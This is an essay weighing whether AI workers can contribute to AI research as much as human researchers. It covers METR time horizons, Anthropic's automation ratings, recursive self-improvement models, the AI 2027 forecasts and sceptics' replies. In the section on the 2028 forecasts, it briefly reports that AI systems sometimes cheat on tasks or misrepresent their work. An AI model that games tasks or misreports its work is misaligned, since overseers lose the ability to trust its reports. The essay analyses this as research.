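# Can AI workers contribute to AI research as well as human researchers? The sceptical arguments and the evidence

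## What AI research consists of and what it means to match a human researcher

AI research is the scientific and engineering work of making better AI systems, from choosing a question to training and testing a model. AI workers are AI systems that carry out research tasks on their own for hours or days, using a computer, the web and other AI systems. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now give these workers a growing share of their research. Many forecasts of very rapid progress depend on how good the workers become. The forecasters expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

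The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good argued that since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

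Good's machine is excellent at research by definition. Present-day forecasters instead have models that score well on tests of research skill, and they must also assume that such models do AI research about as well as human researchers, or soon will. Sceptics doubt that assumption. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University convened experts to discuss the automation of AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* records no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. It also warns that new data may not settle the matter, because people who disagree start from different assumptions about how AI research works. So it helps to look at an ordinary project first.

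### One project from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that her company's training text contains too many near-copies, such as one news story on forty websites or one software licence at the top of thousands of files. A model that reads the same passage forty times may learn little from the last thirty-nine. She wants to know whether removing the copies would produce a better model for the same amount of compute, the computing power available for training models and running experiments. She probably had a dozen other ideas that month, and picking this one before anyone has run the experiment takes what researchers call research taste.

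Next she designs the experiment. Training two full-size models would cost far too much, so she plans two small ones that differ only in their training text. She has to decide how similar two documents must be before one counts as a copy. She needs a measure, such as how well each model predicts test documents kept out of training, and she needs to repeat each run from several random starting points so that she does not mistake luck for a result. If she is careful, she also writes down beforehand how large a gain would justify going on.

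Then she writes the code. The filter must find near-copies among hundreds of millions of documents without comparing every document with every other. This is a real engineering problem, but it has a clear standard of success, because she can plant some copies and see whether the filter catches them. After that she starts the runs and watches them. A machine fails on the second night, and she restarts one model from a saved version.

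The model trained on the filtered text does slightly worse. Many projects would end here, with the conclusion that the idea failed. She has no reason from the score to suspect the test, but she looks through the test documents and notices that many are near-copies of documents in the unfiltered training text. The model trained on that text had, in effect, seen some of the answers. Once she removes those documents from the test, the model trained on the filtered text does slightly better.

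Now she must decide whether to continue. A stricter filter might increase the gain, or no further gain may be possible, and each further round takes a week and uses some compute that a colleague wants. If she continues, the last stage is a test at larger scale. Improvements in small models can shrink or vanish in large ones, so a company would try the filter on several models of increasing size before using it in a full training run.

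The example is invented, but it follows the usual pattern. In *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about their work. The researchers described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in work as varied as designing model architectures and curating datasets. Forming hypotheses was quick and implementing them took most of the effort, but both were crucial. An AI worker that takes over the coding can therefore save researchers a large part of their hours while still leaving them to choose what to code.

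To take on any of these stages, a model also needs a scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions and keeps it working. The same model may do better in one scaffold than in another, so METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had to choose scaffolds as well as models when it compared AI systems with human experts on research tasks. It ran each of two early models in two scaffolds.

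### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a newsletter post by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, gives a finer breakdown than the stages above. O\*NET is the database that economists use to study automation in the United States, and it describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each. Its entries for computer researchers are too vague to help much here (one task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software"), so Denain, Kwon and Ho set out to build a narrower list for frontier AI companies.

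Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) groups over sixty tasks into six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Most of the near-copies project fits these categories. Choosing the question belongs under Decide, the filter under Build, and the discovery about the test documents under Analyze. The list also includes work that a small project barely involves, such as the Run tasks of watching training runs, keeping large clusters of machines working, and keeping the service stable for the public.

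Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the researcher's filter.

| Rating | Meaning | Writing the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no use | AI adds nothing | She writes all of it herself |
| 1, marginal | AI is an occasional convenience, for example in looking things up | She asks for the name of a library function |
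| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts; the person mostly drives and reviews everything | An AI system drafts short functions as she works |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; the person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | An AI system writes each module to her outline |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for a near-copy filter, corrects one mistake and approves the result |
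| 5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | An AI worker builds, tests and installs the filter by itself |

The ratings are their authors' judgement, and Epoch AI presents the list as a first attempt based on existing literature and brainstorming. Assessments of this kind tend to rate engineering as easier for AI than choosing ideas. The researchers Owen interviewed already thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than idea generation, and they named reasoning, novelty and reliability as the difficulties. Denain and his colleagues broke down the tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, in especially fine detail because people disagree so much about them.

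Anthropic has since applied the same scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the work it measured had reached level 5. These figures are self-reported, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The figures also don't show which quarter of the work the models lead. If it is mostly filters and bug fixes, it could be a quarter of the labour but a much smaller share of the value. It could also be a larger share of the value than of the labour,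 though that seems less likely at a company where no measured work is fully autonomous.

Before anyone had such a list, forecasters relied on rougher measures, above all the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured that model's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes for 80%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

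In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic points out that METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the model runs for five hours. Anthropic reports that in its coding tool, Claude Code, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. A long horizon also does not cover a researcher's whole job. Epoch AI contrasts adapting one small language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

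### Completing tasks, replacing a researcher and speeding up progress

Arguments about AI research often mix up three claims. The weakest is that an AI worker can complete research tasks. A stronger claim is that it can replace a researcher, so that a team could lose that person and get as much done. The third is that the work of AI systems speeds up AI progress, which concerns the field as a whole rather than any particular worker.

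The near-copies project shows how much these can differ. Suppose an AI worker writes the filter in an hour and the filter passes every test. The AI worker has completed a research task that would have taken the researcher four days. But she did not write the code, and a mistake in it would spoil the experiment, so she spends four days reading it and checking what the filter removes, and the project ends on the same date as before. Suppose the AI worker also reads the results, reports correctly that the filtered model scored worse, and recommends dropping the idea. It has again done what it was asked to do, but a team without the researcher would have lost a useful improvement.

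Software developers have lost time in a similar way in practice. METR (2026) recalls its earlier finding that experienced open-source developers took 20% *longer* over their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. That result concerns ordinary software and old tools, so the number shouldn't be applied to the present. METR's newer experiment gave an unreliable signal, largely because many developers no longer wished to work without AI, and METR thinks this probably made the measured benefit too small. Checking AI output still takes time, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once its models were producing so much of the code.

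AI can also speed up progress without replacing any researchers. METR (2026) argued in May that a risk report from Anthropic missed the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially well before it automated all of it. By November there was evidence of this in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and interviews at the company. According to the summary in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which staff used mainly as a research assistant while people stayed in control. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the estimate makes it hard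 to argue that AI systems contribute nothing to progress. Whether they could do the researchers' job is a separate question. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish takes METR to conclude that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Tests of research skill bear most directly on the modest claim. In the comparison mentioned earlier, METR collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts at seven research tasks and gave AI systems the same tasks under equivalent conditions. METR reasoned that if the AI systems did much worse than the experts, they probably could not automate the experts' work. That inference is sensible, but matching the experts would not show that the AI systems could automate their work, because the tasks may omit whatever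 makes the experts valuable. Anthropic also concedes that public benchmarks "can't reveal the impact AI systems are having on speeding up AI development itself".

Many researchers have nonetheless expected the claims to be true together. Six of the eight people Epoch AI interviewed predicted that if AI could solve the evaluations under discussion by itself, it would automate a substantial fraction of researchers' working hours. That prediction may well be right, but it covers only working hours.

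### The thesis under dispute

The sceptical thesis is that making valuable contributions to AI research is harder for AI systems than their success on research tasks suggests. If this is right, AI workers will match skilled researchers on test tasks long before they can replace those researchers. A direct test would give AI workers the same compute and deadline as a human research team, then compare how much each group improved the next model. Other evidence can also count for or against the thesis, to the extent that it resembles this experiment.

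Stated this way, the thesis concerns a gap between doing research tasks and doing the job. A sceptic therefore gains little by pointing to a research task that AI workers still fail, because a worker who fails at both the tasks and the job shows no gap. The thesis also allows that AI workers may eventually close the gap. It is only about what we can reasonably expect given today's test results, so it is weaker than the claim that machines can never do original research, and much easier to defend.

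The number of workers complicates the comparison. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A company that can run thousands of AI workers has no reason to replace people with them one for one. Having many workers would help a great deal with finding the best setting for the near-copy filter, since each can try a different one. But it might not help anyone notice that the test documents were contaminated, if the workers all tended to accept the score in the same way.

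People often confuse two other doubts about rapid self-improvement with the doubt that AI workers can match human researchers. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues among other things that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so the same research effort yields less and less. Others point out that experiments need compute, which stays scarce however many researchers are available. Both objections would apply just as well if every AI worker were a brilliant human scientist, and Thorstad explicitly grants, for the sake of argument, that AI systems may approach human intelligence. Someone could therefore believe that AI workers will soon be as good as any researcher at Anthropic and still expect progress to slow down.

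## The case that AI workers will contribute as much as human researchers

People who expect AI workers to contribute as much as human researchers mostly argue from what AI researchers do all day. They think that most of this work is ordinary, that ordinary work produced most of the field's progress, that a company can run as many copies of an AI worker as its compute allows, and that training can supply whatever judgement AI workers still lack. Some of these claims require abler AI workers than others, so we can ask whether each would hold if AI workers became only average researchers, able to complete a sensible project but with no better ideas than the typical employee of a frontier AI company.

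### Most research labour is ordinary

In *Automating AI Research*, a May issue of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark (2026) points out that much of AI researchers' work breaks down into tasks of a few hours, such as cleaning data, reading it and launching experiments. Clark co-founded Anthropic, though he says that he reasons mainly from public evidence. The time horizons of the best models had already passed a few hours when he wrote. He also cites Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thinks it reasonable to expect models to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. One model also doesn't have to manage a whole project alone, because in coding tools such as Claude Code one AI system can already supervise several others.

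Most of the near-copies project is work like this. The filter took four days, and launching the runs or restarting a failed one takes much less time.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that to expect substantial automation soon, a reader must believe that AI research consists largely of work like finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, and that much of this work reduces to software engineering. The reader must also believe that AI models are reaching high levels of human competence, and that the companies are serious about their plans and honest about how much of their code AI writes. The essay asks readers to accept all of this and treats the older debates about capability as largely settled.

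The doubtful step is reducing AI research to software engineering. Running an experiment is a software job, but deciding which comparison would answer the research question is only partly one. Clark's version is similarly weak because it treats a project as the sum of its short tasks. The researcher in the near-copies project noticed the contaminated test documents in perhaps an hour, but checking the test for faults wasn't on her task list. An AI worker with a 100-hour horizon could finish every task on that list and still miss the contamination.

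For this part of the case, AI workers only need to be as good as average researchers, because most of the people who now do the work are average. This implies that AI workers can take over most of the labour. To conclude that they will also make most of the contributions, proponents need a further claim about where progress comes from.

### Progress without brilliance

Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. As he describes it, researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, such as the data or the compute, fix what breaks and scale it again. He calls most of this "meat and potatoes" engineering. Much of the remaining work is running known experiments with different settings. Intuition helps in picking the settings, but a company can also automate the search.

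Clark allows for exceptions such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and the mixture-of-experts model (which uses only part of itself for each input). Ideas like these made AI systems far more efficient, but they are rare. He therefore thinks it a safe bet that even fairly uncreative AI systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with original ideas.

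Clark's argument is the part of the case least weakened if AI workers are only average, since he designed it for such workers. But it assumes that we can predict what more engineering would achieve from how past work was divided between engineering and insight. Even if nine-tenths of the hours since 2017 went into scaling and repairing transformers, those hours were productive because of the transformer, and ten times as many hours on an older design might have achieved much less. The loop Clark describes also uses growing amounts of compute, so some of the progress he credits to methodical engineering came from buying more chips.

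Clark gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. He gives only 30% for 2027 because he thinks AI research needs some unorthodox insight and, as of May, he had not seen AI systems show it in a major way. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he thinks the current approach will have proved fundamentally deficient and people will have to invent the way forward. Training a successor is a little different from matching human researchers, because a model might train a slightly better successor by following a known recipe that the best people at the company could have improved.

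### Copies, speed and shared lessons

A company can run as many copies of a trained model as it has compute for, but it cannot duplicate its best researcher. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the non-profit research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that if AI systems could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, the company could soon run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers. Davidson, a senior fellow at Forethought, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that there might be only "double digits" of top people driving the biggest innovations today. A company with AI systems of that quality could have thousands or millions.

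The copies could also work through the night, and they might work faster than people. Human researchers pass on what they learn through conversations and papers, and much of it never reaches the colleagues who need it. A company could record one AI worker's discovery in notes that every copy reads, or use it to train the next model.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large an AI research workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a day. On a test of AI research skill, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, according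 to the paper, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies now employ.

The calculation assumes that expert-level AI systems will cost about as much to run as today's models, and that eight hours of tokens will match a day of expert research in quality.

Proponents expect this workforce to grow, because AI workers would improve the software that they themselves run on. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

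dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better AI workers, so the paper assumes E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

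Across three subfields of AI research, λ averages about 1.40 and β about 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The inputs are uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. A λ of 1.40 also implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by about 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that extra researchers duplicate each other's efforts. One likely reason for the high λ is that compute grew quickly in the same years as the research workforce, so some of the gains attributed to researchers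 may have come from compute. Chan and colleagues say that this would bias r upward. They also mention influences that would bias it downward, such as the omission from most estimates of improvements made after a model's initial training.

The argument from copies is about what would happen *if* AI workers matched human researchers. Eth and Davidson make this match part of their definition. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set a similar condition for a more modest argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect roughly a century's technological progress in a decade, even without AI systems improving themselves, but only once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers.

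The conclusion is weaker if AI workers are only as good as average researchers. Davidson thinks that a few dozen of the thousands of people at the frontier companies drive the biggest innovations. If he is right, the number of researchers matters much less than who they are, and a million AI workers who match an average researcher would contribute far less than a million who match the best. Chan and colleagues also note in their supplement that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They give this as a reason to expect larger gains as AI systems become more capable, but it is equally a reason to expect smaller gains at first.

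### Judgement as a trainable skill

So the strong conclusion requires AI workers with the judgement of very good researchers, and proponents see no reason why training could not produce them. One of the more concrete proposals appears in a comment on Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. The commenter was defending AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, against Lambert's criticism.

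The proposal relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A company could have a model suggest changes to a training method, test each one on a small scale and reward the suggestions that improved performance. It could also train a model to forecast the results of training runs. If neither method taught good judgement directly, the ability might still carry over from other training, as many current abilities did. Davidson adds, in Transformer, that AI companies are well placed to do this because they produce the relevant data themselves, namely examples of how their staff do research.

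The proposal has some basis, because AI research offers quicker feedback than, say, biology. But it depends on small, fast experiments rewarding the same judgement that matters in large, slow ones. In the near-copies project, a company that used the first, misleading score as a reward would have trained its AI workers to drop a good idea. It could have repaired the test once somebody had found the fault, but finding the fault took judgement. The commenter agrees that whether reinforcement learning can produce good AI researchers is "a big unknown".

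If training produces only average judgement, AI workers would still contribute as much as most human researchers, though not as much as the best. Proponents can fairly reply that average AI workers would not need to make the great discoveries themselves if they could help build a successor that did. AI 2027 describes roughly this path.

### From automated coder to automated researcher

AI 2027 divides the path into stages, beginning with a "superhuman coder". *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* says a company has reached this stage when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has research engineers. Each AI coder must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would therefore have 3,000 AI coders, which together could do as much coding as 90,000 engineers who were each as fast as its best.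 The definition covers carrying out experiments but not coming up with ideas or setting priorities.

The forecasters expect more of the first superhuman coder than the definition requires. Two of them estimate in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* that it will have at least the research taste of the median researcher at a frontier company. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines the next stage, the "superhuman AI researcher", as a system that can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies.

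The Interconnects comment estimates that superhuman coders would make AI research about 5 times as fast, and superhuman AI researchers about 25 times as fast. In the second case, 200,000 copies run on a fifth of the company's compute, each at 40 times human speed, which is equivalent to 8 million workers at human speed. By this estimate, even a vast amount of excellent coding speeds up research only fivefold, and the larger speedup depends on AI systems that can do all of the research. AI 2027 therefore distinguishes coding from research, though critics sometimes accuse forecasts like this of confusing the two.

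The stages also roughly answer the question about average workers. A superhuman coder with median taste is an average researcher with extraordinary engineering skill, and AI 2027 assigns it a factor of five. The commenter thinks that is too high and expects about three. A threefold acceleration would still be very large by ordinary standards, though well short of a factor of 25.

The timing then depends on how long the second stage takes to arrive. AI 2027 assumes that unassisted people would need about five years to get from superhuman coders to superhuman AI researchers, and that AI help would shorten this considerably. If the coders tripled the speed of research throughout, five years would become twenty months, but a gap that needed thirty years of human work would still take ten. The commenter defends a range of 3 to 10 years, mainly because the field went from AlexNet, an early image-recognition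 network, to GPT-4 in about ten years, and the remaining gap feels much smaller. They concede that much of that earlier progress came from more compute. The size of the remaining gap is also an impression, not a measurement. The commenter agrees that the estimate is not well grounded, but knows of no better way to make one.

Lambert replied that he rejected the assumptions near the start of this chain. He doubts the factor of five, and he does not think current gains in coding are producing models with better scientific reasoning and intuition. He had also argued that companies short of compute were unlikely to give AI workers free use of billions of dollars' worth of it. The commenter answers that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year, and that AI workers who sped this up could save more compute than they used. That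 seems right if AI workers are as productive as AI 2027 supposes, which Lambert doubts.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now expects AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding. This is a significant reason why its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than its earlier model did.

### The forecasts for 2028

Clark quotes OpenAI's aim of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. That month, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported having AI systems that routinely complete research and development tasks that would take its staff days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intern as working under human direction on well-defined tasks, while people still set the research priorities. It gives March 2028, about eighteen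 months after the intern's target date, as the target for an automated AI researcher, which could presumably find some of its own research questions.

Setting a target is only weak evidence that it can be met. Clark notes that several start-ups have the same goal, including one with $500 million in new funding, and he infers that this much investment should lead to at least some progress. He adds that Google DeepMind seems more reserved, having said only that companies should automate alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) when that becomes feasible.

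Chan and colleagues think AI will probably automate much more AI research within a few years, and that the possibility of full automation in that time deserves to be taken seriously. Their paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. Clark, Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper does not independently support the arguments above. But it shows that people in the mainstream of the field now hold these expectations too.

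The paper's most specific forecast, based on "some tentative extrapolations", is that AI systems may automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The extrapolations use METR's time horizons, which at first doubled about every seven months and have doubled about every three since 2024. From a horizon of 16 hours in the spring of 2026, doubling every three months would lead to about 6,500 hours by mid-2028, or more than three years of full-time work, while doubling every seven months would lead to about 210 hours, or five weeks. Systems also fail about half the time on tasks at their 50% horizon, and each failure wastes more work when the project takes months.

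The paper acknowledges that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days. According to the paper, the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. It lists four things that could hold progress back: diminishing returns, shortages of compute or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes such as training runs that take a long time.

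Of these, the tasks that resist automation bear most directly on whether AI workers can match people. Chan and colleagues rely here on a theoretical result from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Chan and colleagues infer that automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks if it advanced fast enough in both software and hardware. They add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest. If choosing what to work on turned out to be one of them, millions of average AI workers could finish their experiments quickly and then have to wait for a few people to choose the next ones.

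## The sceptics' case and how strong a claim it makes

Sceptics think that choosing what to work on is just the kind of task that will stay hard to automate. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the value of AI research comes from a few decisions that are hard to specify or grade.
2. AI systems improve fastest at work that people can specify and grade.
3. So AI workers' contributions to AI research will lag behind their scores on research tasks.

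In the near-copies project, the researcher made at least two decisions of this kind. She picked the idea over a dozen others, and she looked for a fault in the test after a disappointing result. Nobody could have graded either decision when she made it. The filter took her much longer, but she could check it with planted copies, and a company could train AI workers on thousands of similar filters.

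The argument also assumes that skill at gradable work does not carry over very well to the decisions, though sceptics often leave this unstated. A model that has written ten thousand filters, and seen what each did to the trained model, might also learn which data experiments are worth running. In that case, both premises could be true and the conclusion false. The conclusion also leaves open how long the lag will last, so someone who expects it to last three years and someone who expects it to last forever can both accept the argument.

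### Nathan Lambert's two essays

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models himself, gives one of the most detailed defences of the premises in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, his April 2025 reply to AI 2027. He says that AI companies treat benchmarks as training goals. When FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two very hard tests, came out, the leading models scored about 0 to 5%, and models released soon afterwards scored above 20%. The companies can't train on the test questions, but they can pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical, and Lambert says this is very common. If so, when scores on a new test climb from almost nothing to almost perfect in eighteen months, the rise partly reflects the decision to work on that test. It is weak evidence about tasks that nobody has targeted, though people take it to mean that models are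 quickly getting better at everything.

Even without such targeting, a score may not predict anything beyond the test. Before psychologists rely on an intelligence test, they check whether its results predict performance elsewhere. AI researchers have done much less of this for benchmarks. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to rapid gains on science questions, coding problems and machine learning tasks when they argue that models may soon match human researchers. Someone who doubts that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 can fairly ask for evidence that these scores predict research ability.

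Lambert also does not think that progress is limited by the parts of AI research that resemble a game. The AI systems that surpassed people by the widest margin, such as the Go program AlphaGo, learned in settings where nothing outside the game mattered. Some parts of AI research are similar, such as reducing a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. But in Interconnects, Lambert describes researchers poking around in the data, building up intuitions and launching "yolo runs", training runs that they gamble on because of a lingering feeling. He thinks rapid trial and error can make a model a bit better, but would not have given anyone the idea of training GPT-3, or of scaling up reinforcement learning to get o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

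One of his examples comes from his own work on Tülu 3, a family of openly released models. His team found that a small set of artificial examples, meant to teach models to follow instructions, also improved their mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, since no score would have led anyone to it step by step. But the example doesn't support his case very well, because thousands of AI workers, each trying a different small dataset and running every available test on the result, would probably make lucky finds more often than his team did.

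The 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not transform any field within a few years. Mathematics now looks like a counterexample, though it is a field where computers can check the answers.

By 2026 Lambert had conceded a good deal. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he calls coding assistants superhuman, expects at least a year of rapid progress and agrees that models are already helping to improve themselves. He still rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he thinks assumes that models can keep producing better models on their own, that each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency as it continues. He expects enough friction to make progress look more linear than exponential.

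Part of the friction, Lambert argues, is that the research AI workers can automate is too narrow. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's tool autoresearch, for example, lets AI agents run experiments to lower a model's loss, but a lower loss does not always make a model more useful to people. The best researchers, according to Lambert, make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in doing post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training) well lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. That figure is an experienced practitioner's impression, not a measurement. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, a set of methods for finding model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

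More friction comes from adding workers. A researcher gains a lot from three or four AI agents, and some people can make use of thirty or forty, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 tasks a day. He adds that copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. To show the limit he cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast, the speed of the whole job increases by a factor of

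1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 20% of a researcher's work a thousand times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.25 times as fast, but if it speeds up 90% of the work that much, the job becomes about ten times as fast. Amdahl's law therefore doesn't favour the sceptics by itself, because the overall speedup depends almost entirely on how much of the work can't be automated. Lambert also assumes that a person has to hand out the 300 tasks. He says AI systems will soon have the same trouble finding enough work for one another, but he gives little argument for this.

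Lambert also mentions company politics, since people will keep deciding who gets compute, but he does not consider it a large obstacle. He expects AI to automate engineering first and then basic research on models, including the choice of settings and even architectures. He thinks AI might replace most remote workers, which would meet the everyday definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). But he doubts that AI systems will discover the next major approach after reasoning models, and he does not expect them to take the jobs of top AI researchers any time soon.

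### The work between the tasks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, could accept almost any test result without changing his view. In September 2026 he responded to Anthropic's ratings of how much of its own research Claude leads. He pointed out that automating tasks differs from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expects people to be able to hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task. He expects them to keep the "interstitial" tasks, the work between the specified tasks that is hard to formalise but still essential.

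Narayanan's group tested AI workers on open-ended research, in which the worker must decide what to test, what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach. In these shadow evaluations, researchers grade an AI worker's answer to the question their own unpublished paper addresses. The AI workers showed limits in creativity and judgement, but Narayanan does not rely on those limits in his argument because AI companies may soon overcome them.

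This makes Narayanan's position robust but hard to test. The researcher in the near-copies project was doing interstitial work when she looked through the test documents, but as soon as somebody adds "check the test for near-copies" to a checklist, an AI worker can do it. If AI workers took over one piece of interstitial work after another, Narayanan could say each time that people had learned to specify it. His prediction would clearly fail only if AI workers did such work before anyone had written it down.

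It fits a broader view that Narayanan developed with Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to transform society. Narayanan expects this to take decades, and in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he compares it to the electrification of factories. Factory owners first tried to put electric generators where their steam engines had been, and it took about forty years to work out how to rearrange factories around electric power. He says "We're not AI skeptics", and that he takes recursive self-improvement seriously but isn't very worried about it.

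The comparison with factories seems weaker for AI research than for the rest of the economy. Anthropic and OpenAI both build and use AI workers, and they can reorganise a research team much faster than a manufacturer could rebuild a factory.

### Slower, not as good as the best, or never

Sceptics can mean at least three things by saying that AI workers will lag. They may mean only that AI workers will take longer to match human researchers than Clark or AI 2027 predicts, that AI workers will match ordinary researchers but not the leading ones, or that AI systems of the present kind will never match human researchers.

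The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who was lead author on *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two men agreed much more than Patel had expected. The writer Ramez Naam, also a sceptic, expects very rapid progress but estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

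Lambert thinks AI workers will match ordinary researchers first, though he says "any time soon", so his claim is also partly about timing. The claim could matter a great deal even if it is true only of the few dozen researchers who, Davidson estimates, drive the biggest innovations. Narayanan fits this category less well, because ordinary researchers do interstitial work too.

Few people defend the claim that present AI systems will never match researchers. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi comes fairly close in a statement quoted in Häggström's *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026). She calls it baseless to claim that AI will probably surpass us by 2030, because nobody can say exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than us. Häggström replies that her argument would rule out predicting any invention, since nobody can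 describe an invention exactly before it exists. The argument also overlooks how developers build AI systems. They did not know which operations would let a model write good code, but training produced some that worked.

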